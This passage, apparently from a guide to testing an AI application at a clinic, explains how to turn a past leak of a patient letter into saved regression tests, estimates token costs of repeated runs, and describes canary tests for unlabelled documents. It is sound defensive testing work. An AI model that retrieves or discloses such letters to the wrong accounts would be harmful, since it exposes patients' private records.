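The question then becomes a regression test, which the developer repeats after every change to check that the old fault hasn't come back. The saved test needs the exact messages, the account, the expected chunks and the condition for passing. IMDA also recommends rerunning variants of the prompt and checking that the new filter hasn't caused new failures. The clinic should run its saved tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, a tool, a filter or the way it splits documents, and whenever its supplier updates the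 model without being asked.

Running each of 20 saved prompts 50 times would take 1,000 messages and about 3.6 million input tokens, which is reasonable for a small edit to the system prompt. Running each prompt 300 times before changing the model would take 6,000 messages and about 21 million tokens.

At the clinic, the letter is perhaps most likely to leak again after routine maintenance, such as moving the documents to a new database and losing their patient labels. The application should refuse to retrieve any letter without a label. The developer can test this by adding an unlabelled letter with its own canary, asking about it from several accounts, and checking that the search never returns it.
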